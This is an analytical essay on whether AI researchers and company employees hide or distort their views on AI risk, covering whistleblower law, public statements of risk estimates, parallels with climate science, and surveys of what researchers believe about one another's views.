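The letter says that broad confidentiality agreements prevented its signatories from voicing concerns except to the companies that might be failing to address them. Some also feared retaliation. They asked companies to accept four principles:

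1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
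4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle would prohibit terms like those in OpenAI's exit agreements. The fourth would excuse some breaches of confidentiality, which is more than companies usually allow. The signatories accepted that employees should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one exists, but wanted them to be free to go public until then. The Decoder reported that OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline. The signatories asked for anonymity that staff could verify and a way to reach people outside the company.

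The signatories mention the possible extinction of humanity but give no probability for it. The letter is direct evidence that some employees felt unable to say all they wanted to. It doesn't show how dangerous they privately thought AI was, or how many of their colleagues agreed.

### What the law protects

Most whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, so someone who thinks a lawful project is too dangerous may have no violation to report. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. One federal statute covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Private-sector workers generally have protection only for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of legal violations.

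California has gone further with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*). The law bars frontier developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The employee does not have to identify a law that the company has broken.

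SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

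The law also limits this protection to employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her duties may not qualify, though an older California law still protects her right to report violations.

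SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and covered colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. It does not list journalists or the public. The researcher who told her sister that she put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent could report a specific danger to the attorney general if she worked on safety incidents in California and had good grounds. SB 53 would not protect her if she gave the reporter that figure.

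Within those limits, the law does make speaking out less risky. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on their response to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to the action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This burden of proof helps in cases like the OpenAI executive's, where the two sides disagree about the motive for a dismissal.

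SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This covers some statements a company might make to hide a danger, but it does not require employees to reveal their private estimates of the risk.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect more people. It covers current and former employees and contractors, whatever their duties. It would protect them for reporting security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Courts could order reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

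The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers, but again not to the press. A general p(doom) would probably not be protected even in a letter to Congress, because an estimate that AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe doesn't identify a specific danger or show that an employer has failed to respond to one.

Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced it in May 2025, had tried to speed it through by unanimous consent in late September. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal law, which would require large developers to protect whistleblowers and would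 override some state laws on AI risk, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act applies the EU's existing Whistleblowing Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that this protection against retaliation was to apply automatically from 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but some member states may be late in implementing it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the Act.

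European staff can send confidential reports to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the Act, but the reports must concern an infringement. A researcher can report her employer if she believes it has skipped a required safety assessment, but she may not be able to if she believes it is endangering the world while following every rule.

### Employees who have spoken freely

Some employees state high estimates of AI risk under their own names. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted his on X in September 2026, in support of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company over safety. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* quotes the figure as ">10 per cent", but *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report on the news site KSL, misreported it as under 10 per cent.

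Hubinger also criticised his employer, Anthropic. According to CNN, he said the company meant well but had no plan to avoid superintelligence that humans might be unable to control. Anthropic told CNN that it had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". It did not dispute his estimate. Hubinger soon added that Anthropic had acknowledged the concern in its own risk report but considered present systems unlikely to gain such power. He may have wanted to be precise or felt pressure to soften what he had said.

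Employees probably risk less by giving a high estimate at Anthropic than they would at a company whose leaders dismiss the danger. Hubinger's figure doesn't contradict Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25 per cent. OpenAI's leaders also give general warnings. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them.

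An employee probably risks more by objecting to a particular launch than by giving a general estimate of risk, because the objection threatens a product and the colleagues who built it. The objection may also depend on confidential evidence, which a p(doom) does not. Employees' published risk estimates may therefore be closer to their private opinions than their public comments on their employers' plans are. The cases of Hubinger and the dismissed OpenAI executive fit this explanation, but they come from different companies, so the employer rather than the topic could explain the difference. Hubinger also leads a team, and a junior researcher who wrote the same words might have received a different response.

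## Deliberate understatement and pressure to exaggerate

Some people understate the danger from AI, even though nobody threatens to punish them, because they expect a milder message to do more good. In Kuran's terms, they give up expressive utility for a better chance of changing what a government or company does. This may not count as preference falsification, which requires social pressure, but it can mislead listeners just as badly.

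### Why some people hold back

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, an AI policy worker in Washington describes often being tempted to mention extinction briefly and move on to terrorists or biological weapons, which are also real worries and easier to connect with a bill. One reason was a second-hand story about someone who raised the risk of extinction with a congressional office and was then taken less seriously. Other staffers also advised against the subject, though without citing cases. Explaining how AI might take over the world, and what that has to do with the policy on the table, also takes a long time.

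Staff at AI companies have a different kind of access to protect. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) urged those who privately favour a ban on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to say so publicly. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined in the comments. He thought that a ban was unlikely to pass and that a public statement from him would either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the company whom he hoped to influence. He was less afraid of being fired than of senior managers coming to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers.

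Another commenter had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but had come to think the call was premature. He expected evidence of danger to be stronger in a few years, and worried that early calls for a pause could use up the political will needed for a later one.

### Is it lying?

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who founded the AI company Conjecture, call this kind of tact lying. They had discussed a halt to AGI development with researchers, investors and politicians. Too many, they write, thought that a halt would be best but was infeasible, and that asking for it would damage their credibility on smaller measures. Leahy and Alfour argue that a person who hides a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false is lying, whatever her intentions.

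Their main example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's commitment to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They claim that many people in the AI safety community praised these policies publicly while privately thinking that all progress towards AGI should stop, and that this hurt those who called for a stop. Critics could tell them they were a small minority even within their own community, and Dario Amodei could present a moratorium as an extreme position.

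One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't misrepresent her preference for $20 elsewhere. The commenter also thought "mislead" would have been a fairer word than "lie".

The reply is right about advocacy but not about evasion. A researcher can endorse a responsible scaling policy as the best measure available without misleading anyone about her views, but she probably does mislead a senator if he asks whether she would prefer a halt and she changes the subject. Habryka similarly sympathises with people who skip a long explanation, but not with those who dodge a direct question. He cites a hearing at which a senator asked Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, how likely "apocalyptic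 risks" from AI were and how soon they might come. Matheny answered that he didn't know. Habryka thought this was deliberately obscure, but an honest expert could give the same answer to a question that nobody knows how to settle.

Leahy and Alfour's evidence is hard to check because it comes from private conversations, and they don't say how many people they talked to or how many of them held back. Private conversations also have their own pressures, since someone talking to two people who want AGI development stopped may agree out of politeness that "a saner world" would stop it.

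The tactic could also backfire. Habryka feared that officials who discovered people hiding their beliefs and connections would stop trusting the whole community. He thought the risk had grown since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had close ties to the effective altruism movement, to which many AI safety researchers belong. The policy worker thought colleagues often overestimated the downsides of being honest.

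### Soares's case for candour

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argued in 2025 that candour also works better. He was about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. In his view, listeners treat a speaker's worry about extinction as shameful if she seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she treats it as sensible.

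Soares supported this with anecdotes, including one about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

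He also described seeking endorsements for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book privately. That praise could be evidence of preference falsification among politicians, or it may just have been politeness to an author.

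Soares disclosed many of the refusals, including a low response rate from famous people and silence from most people who work in AI. This makes his account more useful, but he still chose the cases, and he was promoting a book. We don't hear from officials who found such talk absurd and never invited the speaker back. One commenter added that the dinner showed which worries appeal to an official but didn't show how people should express them.

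Other commenters distinguished confidence from accuracy. One thought it was a mistake to present a belief as obvious to an audience that doesn't find it obvious. Another wrote that, for someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent, a campaign to stop AI could make many possible futures worse. He therefore couldn't honestly announce that the race "is ridiculous and should stop" without saying what kind of stop he wanted. He compared this to Iranian leftists who confidently called for the end of the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. Soares replied to the first objection that he didn't want anyone to feign certainty. But a person with mixed views who follows his advice on tone could still lead listeners to overestimate her p(doom).

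Soares and a friend also disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians had taken it for ordinary business regulation because it never plainly described a threat of extinction. He acknowledged that the veto fits both explanations. Nobody can test whether a blunter bill would have become law, and a success for blunt speech in 2025 wouldn't prove that it would have worked earlier.

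### What insiders leave out

The exchange between Nanda and Soares under Bagiński and Buteau's post contains better evidence of self-censorship than either man's predictions. Nanda explained that large companies generally let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them not to say anything embarrassing, and that communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast. He said that he says only true things in such interviews, but is careful with the more provocative ones and avoids topics on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He admitted that someone who assumed he was speaking his mind fully in a recent podcast might draw wrong conclusions, but he thought the tradeoff was worthwhile.

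Soares wanted researchers to add, even in passing, that they would rather the whole AI race stopped. Otherwise, he argued, listeners hear cheerful technical talk and conclude that scientists have the danger under control. Nanda doubted that a few more people speaking out would matter when Geoffrey Hinton was already giving the same warning, and guessed that fewer than 50 employees out of thousands would join in. He added that people who don't call for a ban may simply disagree with it.

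Other insiders described very different conditions. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly. For a time he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, yet he was still scared of making people angry enough to fire him. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless. He said he regularly expressed such views inside the company with little social penalty, though he didn't expect this to be true elsewhere. These accounts are first-hand, but they come only from people willing to post in a thread about speaking out.

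### Academic reluctance

University researchers depend on grants and on their field's reputation, though they have no vested shares in an AI company to lose by speaking. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists "Keep it Quiet" among the objections he has met to discussing AI risk. Its proponents fear that public discussion will reduce research funding, invite regulation, damage the field's reputation or bring on another "AI winter", a period in which the field loses funding and interest.

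Yampolskiy describes one case in which a paper explained how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, and senior researchers then contacted the people who wrote it and expressed concern about the paper's effect on AI's development and funding. He doesn't say how many did so or whether they thought the paper was right. They may have considered it alarmist and feared the harm a false alarm would do.

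Yampolskiy also points to conflicts of interest, quoting the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Sinclair is describing someone whose salary has kept him from forming an opinion, not someone who is hiding one. Yampolskiy is an advocate who thinks the danger is undeniable, and he is too quick to treat disagreement as bias. His survey is good evidence that some researchers argue for silence, but it can't show how many follow that advice.

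### The parallel with climate science

Scholars have studied scientists' reluctance to sound alarming more closely in climate research than in AI research. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) describes being questioned in a lawsuit that carmakers brought against California's air regulator. Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, expected the sea to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't think of one, though he had sensed deep concern among glaciologists in conversations and emails.

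Hansen suspected that scientists had learned caution from what happened to those who spoke up. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people treated the critics who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative than him, and thought cautious scientists won funding more easily. After Hansen published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised the paper.

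Hansen's best evidence of preference falsification comes from a conference in the late 1980s, soon after he told Congress that human-made warming had begun. Participants told a journalist that most of them would say in a secret ballot that the warming was probably there. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Kuran described a private preference as what a person would express in a secret ballot. But nobody held the ballot, so the claim about what most would say is the participants' guess about their colleagues.

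Hansen admitted that he couldn't see how to prove that his colleagues were being reticent about sea level, and they may have disagreed with him. To illustrate how fast ice sheets might melt, he supposed that they add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that the amount added doubles each decade. By 2095 the total would be 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 256 = 511 centimetres, or about 5 metres. He conceded that he couldn't prove the ten-year doubling time. A glaciologist who declined to endorse the 5-metre figure might have been timid or found the assumption too speculative.

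In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) more systematically reviewed comparisons of published forecasts with what later happened. They focused on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but the rise from 1993 to 2006 averaged 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperatures were in the upper part of the projected range. The IPCC's projections also left out greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The IPCC's first report, however, had predicted more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred.

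Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one because scientists value restraint and dispassion. Two of the researchers, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer, made a similar case in a later essay with the philosopher Dale Jamieson. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Learned Conservatism of Climate Scientists* (2019) recommends the essay, but it adds little independent support because of the overlap in authorship.

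A 2019 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, argued that the examples instead show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. The permafrost example fits this explanation well, since a scientist can leave out an effect because she can't calculate it, without being afraid of sounding dramatic.

Either explanation could apply to AI. A researcher can measure how often a model gives dangerous advice but not how likely extinction is, so she may keep extinction out of her papers even if she thinks about it often. We can't use the parallel to judge whether AI experts underestimate the danger, because there are no past catastrophes to check their forecasts against. Forecasts that turn out too low don't prove insincerity, because a scientist who has absorbed the norm of restraint may fully believe her cautious estimate.

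### Conformity and funding in the AI safety community

In some circles, people face social disapproval for saying that AI is fairly safe. Bagiński and Buteau proposed that people worried about extinction should praise colleagues who join AI companies while publicly condemning the AI race, and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and say nothing. One commenter didn't want anyone pressured into statements more extreme than their views, but thought the community was far from that. Another replied that this was only because the proposed norm didn't exist yet, and that pressure to make extreme statements would be common once it did.

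A third commenter called the proposal a threat. Buteau denied this and compared the norm to the dirty looks people give someone who takes too much pizza at a conference. He said he didn't want anyone to publicly support something they didn't believe. But withholding respect and friendship is still a reputational penalty in Kuran's sense. The norm formally applies only to people who already privately oppose the race, but outsiders can't tell who they are. A company researcher who is sincerely unworried would face the same suspicion as one who is hiding her fear, and could escape it by sounding worried.

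The discussion also contains evidence against strong conformity. One OpenAI employee wrote that the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were tiny and that he felt good about speeding up AI progress. Another opposed a ban but defended a colleague's freedom to call for coordination against the race. Both had an employer and colleagues outside the forum, so their candour is weak evidence of how openly a young researcher would speak if their friends and job were all in the safety community.

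Funding gives such a researcher another reason to sound worried. Donors who think a catastrophe is likely fund much of the work on preventing it, so a researcher who concludes that the danger is slight weakens the case for her own grant. This motive doesn't prove that anyone has exaggerated. Funders may also push researchers towards moderation. Leahy and Alfour write that they had often been told that most of the AI safety community disagreed with stopping all AGI progress. They took this as a reference to people close to Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety work. A researcher who wanted a grant from Open Philanthropy and believed that people close to it opposed a halt would have had a reason not to call for one.

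Critics of climate science made the same accusation about money, claiming that researchers exaggerated to win grants and media attention. Brysse and colleagues answered it by comparing forecasts with outcomes, a defence that isn't available for forecasts of extinction. They also quote the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who wrote that winning public support requires media coverage, which pushes scientists to "offer up scary scenarios" and leave out their doubts. He added that each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and that he hoped this meant being both, a hope his critics often leave out when they quote him.

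Documented cases of an AI researcher privately giving a lower estimate of AI risk than she gives in public are hard to find. In a discussion on *Richard Ngo's Shortform* of whether an activist was exaggerating AI's risks to win support, one participant said he had seen no evidence of it. This is weak reassurance, since only someone who knew the activist's private estimate could detect the exaggeration.

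### Does talk of extinction sell AI?

Critics who accuse companies of using extinction as marketing argue either that warnings attract investors and customers by making the product sound powerful, or that frightened governments will pass rules only large companies can afford to follow. J. D. Vance has similarly argued that regulation would entrench existing technology companies and make it harder for new ones to compete.

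The best evidence for either form is motive and timing, as when Evan Hubinger gave his estimate weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. But a warning can be both profitable and sincere. To show that one was mere marketing, critics would need something like internal messages in which the same executive gave a much lower estimate. Companies also have reasons to play danger down. Yampolskiy mentions legal liability, lost profits and a possible moratorium. Leahy and Alfour claim that many AI company leaders say privately that progress should stop but won't say so publicly because it would hurt their ability to compete.

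Whether a warning seems self-serving also depends on what the speaker asks for. One participant in the discussion of Bagiński and Buteau's post noted that politicians can hear "there are catastrophic risks" as a request for more money, or as a claim that the speaker's own company should be in charge. A chief executive who asks governments to shut down every AI company, including his own, is harder to accuse of advertising, though he could still be bluffing if he is sure they will refuse.

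### The unworried majority

Sceptics reply that the experts who sign warnings are unrepresentative. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of extinction warnings, has spoken of a silent majority of AI researchers who don't share the fear. Yampolskiy quotes Dubhashi and Lappin, who thought the probability of a "singularity", or runaway growth in machine intelligence, "exceedingly small" and attributed this view to most leading AI researchers. In 2009 a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control.

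Yampolskiy answers that Dubhashi and Lappin misrepresent researchers' views, and that scientists don't settle facts by voting. The second point is true but doesn't help us find out what experts believe. The 2009 panel is direct evidence of expert opinion, but it is old and comes from a public report. Sceptics also cite a survey with open-ended questions, though a researcher who doesn't mention extinction unprompted may still think it possible.

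Even if most researchers are unworried, they may be silent for reasons other than self-censorship. Many work on narrow technical problems and may have no interest in the debate. To show that social pressure keeps them quiet, LeCun's supporters would need evidence that unworried researchers want to speak and expect to suffer for it. People who claim that a silent majority is worried would need the same kind of evidence about worried researchers.

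### The overall direction

Whether people feel pressure to understate or exaggerate the risk probably depends on the institution. In Washington, an adviser gains by sounding moderate. A company may let its staff give a high general estimate of risk but not let them argue on a podcast that the industry should stop. Universities reward researchers for being cautious, and perhaps for leaving out anything they can't measure. People are most likely to benefit from sounding alarmed in organisations whose members and donors already expect catastrophe, though even there, some publicly ask for less than they want.

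Nobody appears to have measured the combined effect of understatement and exaggeration. Measuring it would require comparing private and public answers from the same kinds of people in each institution, then deciding how much weight to give each group. Until someone does this, a legislator who raises every expert's estimate to correct for timidity, or lowers every estimate to correct for hype, will make some estimates less accurate.

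## Misjudging what colleagues believe

If most AI researchers are unworried but silent, as LeCun claims, many may wrongly think they are outnumbered. This would be pluralistic ignorance, which is easier to measure than preference falsification because it takes only two survey questions. Each person says whether she agrees with a statement, then guesses what share of the group agrees. The average guess minus the true share is the group's error.

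Suppose six of the ten people in a launch meeting privately think the launch is reckless, but none of them says so. On an anonymous form, all ten give their own view and guess how many of the ten think the launch is reckless. If the guesses average two, the group has underestimated its own doubts by 40 percentage points. If they average six, the group's estimate is right on average, and the silence has some other cause, such as fear of the boss.

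The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers used paired questions to study their own profession. They suspected that a field's received wisdom depends less on what most members think than on what most members believe most of their colleagues think.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

The main example from AI research is a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems to handle human language, including language models. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022 and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They sought people with at least two recent papers at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and counted 6,323 who qualified. They advertised on Twitter, by email and at a conference, and gave $10 to charity for most respondents. Of the 480 people who completed the survey,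 327 met the publication requirement, about 5 per cent of those eligible.

Respondents could agree or disagree with each statement, strongly or weakly, or decline to take a side. They then guessed what percentage of the eligible researchers would agree, choosing from five ranges (0–20, 20–40 and so on). Michael and colleagues treated each guess as the midpoint of its range, so "20–40" counted as 30 per cent.

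In the conference version of their paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) give the actual and predicted figures for every statement. The table shows the statements closest to AI risk and some of those with the largest prediction errors.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed (per cent) | Average guess (per cent) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58 | 56 | −2 |
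| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73 | 57 | −16 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36 | 37 | +1 |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41 | 35 | −6 |
| Solving some important NLP problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50 | 38 | −12 |
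| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82 | 53 | −29 |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17 | 47 | +30 |

NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 were, on average, almost exactly right about their colleagues' views on catastrophe, so the survey gives no sign that they, as a group, overestimated or underestimated their colleagues' alarm. They also knew that the field was divided over AGI. Their worst errors were about research methods, where they greatly overestimated colleagues' faith in scaling and underestimated colleagues' interest in other sciences.

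The 36 per cent is not the share of researchers with a high p(doom). *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by one of the organisers, explains that respondents interpreted the statement in very different ways. Some had in mind an AI system that fails in unfamiliar conditions and causes a weapons launch. Other respondents told the organisers they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than nuclear war. A reader of the post pointed out that "plausible" could mean a chance of 1 per cent or more to one person and "not impossible" to another.

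The average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are far off. Michael and colleagues sorted respondents by how confident they were in their guesses. Even the most accurate group was wrong by 18.5 points on average across the survey, and the "completely confident" group did worst, at 20.9 points. On regulation, the average guess was only 6 points too low, but 31 per cent of respondents chose the 0–20 range. A researcher who thinks that fewer than one in five colleagues favour regulation, when two in five do, may not say that she favours it too.

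Some of the large errors may reflect ignorance rather than a firm false belief. Suppose the true figure is 17 per cent, 60 per cent of respondents have no idea and choose the middle range, and everyone else correctly chooses 0–20. The average guess is then 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 per cent, twice the true figure. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this drift towards 50 per cent, but it cannot explain the error on linguistic structure, where opinion was evenly split and the average guess was 38 per cent.

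The sample is another weakness. Respondents guessed the views of all eligible researchers, but Michael and colleagues could only compare the guesses with the views of those who took part. Of these, 73 per cent were academics and 58 per cent lived in the United States, where only 35 per cent of the association's members live. A correct guess about the whole field could therefore look wrong. This doesn't fully explain the error on neighbouring sciences, though, because 68 per cent of industry respondents agreed with that statement, well above the average guess of 53 per cent.

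All these figures predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By the time the conference version appeared, Michael and colleagues were suggesting that opinions might have changed, and mentioned GPT-4. Even if the share who think a catastrophe plausible has since risen, researchers may not have noticed the change in one another.

### Alignment researchers' guesses about each other

AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), asked alignment researchers similar questions. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the answers of about 125 researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on LessWrong. Respondents rated statements of the form "I think X" on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and later rated "I think the community believes X" on the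 same scale.

Most alignment researchers surveyed by AE Studio didn't expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought the community did. They also wrongly thought their colleagues considered safety research incompatible with making AI more capable. They were accurate about which research directions others found promising. AE Studio's longer write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which also covers effective altruists, also reports that alignment researchers were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected one another to be.

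On timelines and hope, these researchers overestimated how alarmed their colleagues were. Someone who expected AGI to take decades might have felt more alone in that view than she was, and so felt some pressure to sound worried. AE Studio didn't ask what people had said in public, so the survey can't show whether anyone gave in to that pressure.

More than 60 per cent of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Leahy and Alfour had complained that critics could dismiss those who wanted a halt as a small minority of the AI safety community. The result is some evidence against that dismissal, but it includes support for slowing down, which is a milder demand than a halt, and the 125 people who answered a forum post may not represent the field.

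AE Studio's wording also makes its results harder to interpret than those of the NLP survey. If 60 per cent of a community agrees with a statement and every member knows this, all of them could truthfully agree that "the community believes" it. A chart would then show 60 per cent agreement beside 100 per cent predicted agreement, even though nobody had misjudged the others. The timelines result is less open to this problem, because most people leaned one way and thought the community leaned the other.

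In AE Studio's survey of about 250 effective altruists, most respondents called AI risk a somewhat promising cause but predicted that the community would call it very promising. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Key takeaways*, a researcher on a larger survey replied that people working in effective altruism ranked AI risk among their highest priorities, citing responses from more than 500 staff of effective altruist organisations and 800 people doing direct work. AE Studio answered that the two surveys had asked different questions. If the larger survey is right, AE Studio's respondents may have judged their community correctly and only appeared mistaken because the sample was unrepresentative.

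An earlier survey tested one person's guess about what colleagues believed. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports their answers to two questions. One asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the other asked how likely this was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20 and 30 per cent, but individual answers ranged from about 2 to 98 per cent.

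Bensinger invited readers to predict the results before seeing them, and compared the results with his own forecast from 2017. He had expected at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five organisations to give a probability above 10 per cent to a disaster much like the one in his first question. Of the 19 respondents who most closely fitted his description, 11 (58 per cent) did so. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but he also thought the result cast doubt on his original claim.

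With only 19 respondents, chance could move the result by about 20 points either way. Bensinger also warned that respondents might have raised their answers because they knew he thought the risk was high. If they did, the true share was lower, and he had overestimated his colleagues' worry by even more.

### How honest people come to misjudge one another

Preference falsification can make people misjudge what their colleagues believe, but such a mistake doesn't prove that anyone is hiding their views. In a group of 100 researchers, for example, 20 might think AGI is near and post about it every week. Of the 80 who disagree, 10 might post as often and the other 70 not at all. Someone who judges by the posts would conclude that two-thirds of the group think AGI is near, though the true share is a fifth. Nobody has lied, and the 70 who don't post may just be busy.

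News coverage can have the same effect. A journalist who quotes one alarmed expert and one calm expert in every article may leave readers thinking that experts are evenly divided, whatever the real split.

Michael and colleagues suggest that self-censorship and misreading of open debate may both help explain their results. Of their respondents, 67 per cent agreed that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, but the average guess was 48 per cent. Critics may have been reluctant to speak publicly, or they may have spoken openly and been dismissed as unrepresentative. Respondents also underestimated support for rules restricting the circulation of papers under anonymous review, guessing 51 per cent when the true figure was 63. People had argued fiercely about those rules on Twitter, so a vocal minority of opponents may have seemed larger than it was.

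People can also falsify their own views without misjudging their colleagues' views. If everyone in a laboratory repeated the official line while knowing that the others didn't believe it, their guesses about private opinion would be accurate even though their public statements were false.

Even the close match on catastrophe in the NLP survey doesn't prove that respondents were candid. Suppose half of them privately thought a catastrophe plausible, but only 36 per cent admitted it, even on an anonymous form. If they guessed their colleagues' views from equally guarded conversations, the average guess could also be about 36 per cent. The two figures would match because social pressure had lowered both.

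A survey could help separate these explanations by also asking what each person last told colleagues about the subject. Falsification would be the better explanation if many people reported private worry, recalled sounding calm, and guessed that few others were worried. A loud minority would be the more likely explanation if people recalled saying what they thought, or saying nothing because nobody had asked. Some people would misremember what they said or be embarrassed to admit that it differed from what they thought, so the answers would probably understate falsification.

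### Does correcting the error change behaviour?

In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether people act differently once they learn what others think. They ran the experiment in Saudi Arabia, where by custom a woman needed the approval of a male guardian, usually her husband or father, to take a job. Fewer than 15 per cent of women and girls over 15 were in the labour market in 2017, according to a summary of the experiment by the research centre J-PAL, *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*.

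Bursztyn and colleagues asked 500 married men whether they supported women working outside the home, and how many similar men they thought did. The great majority privately supported it; *Understanding Cultural Constraints to Female Labor Force* (2021), a later study set in Qatar, gives the figure as 87 per cent. But the men substantially underestimated one another's support, even when judging men from their own social setting, such as neighbours.

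The economists then told a randomly chosen group of the men the true level of support. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, even though doing so meant giving something up. Bursztyn and colleagues reported in a 2018 working paper that, four months later, the men's wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. In a separate experiment with a local company, women who learned the true level of support were more likely to switch from a temporary job at home to one outside it.

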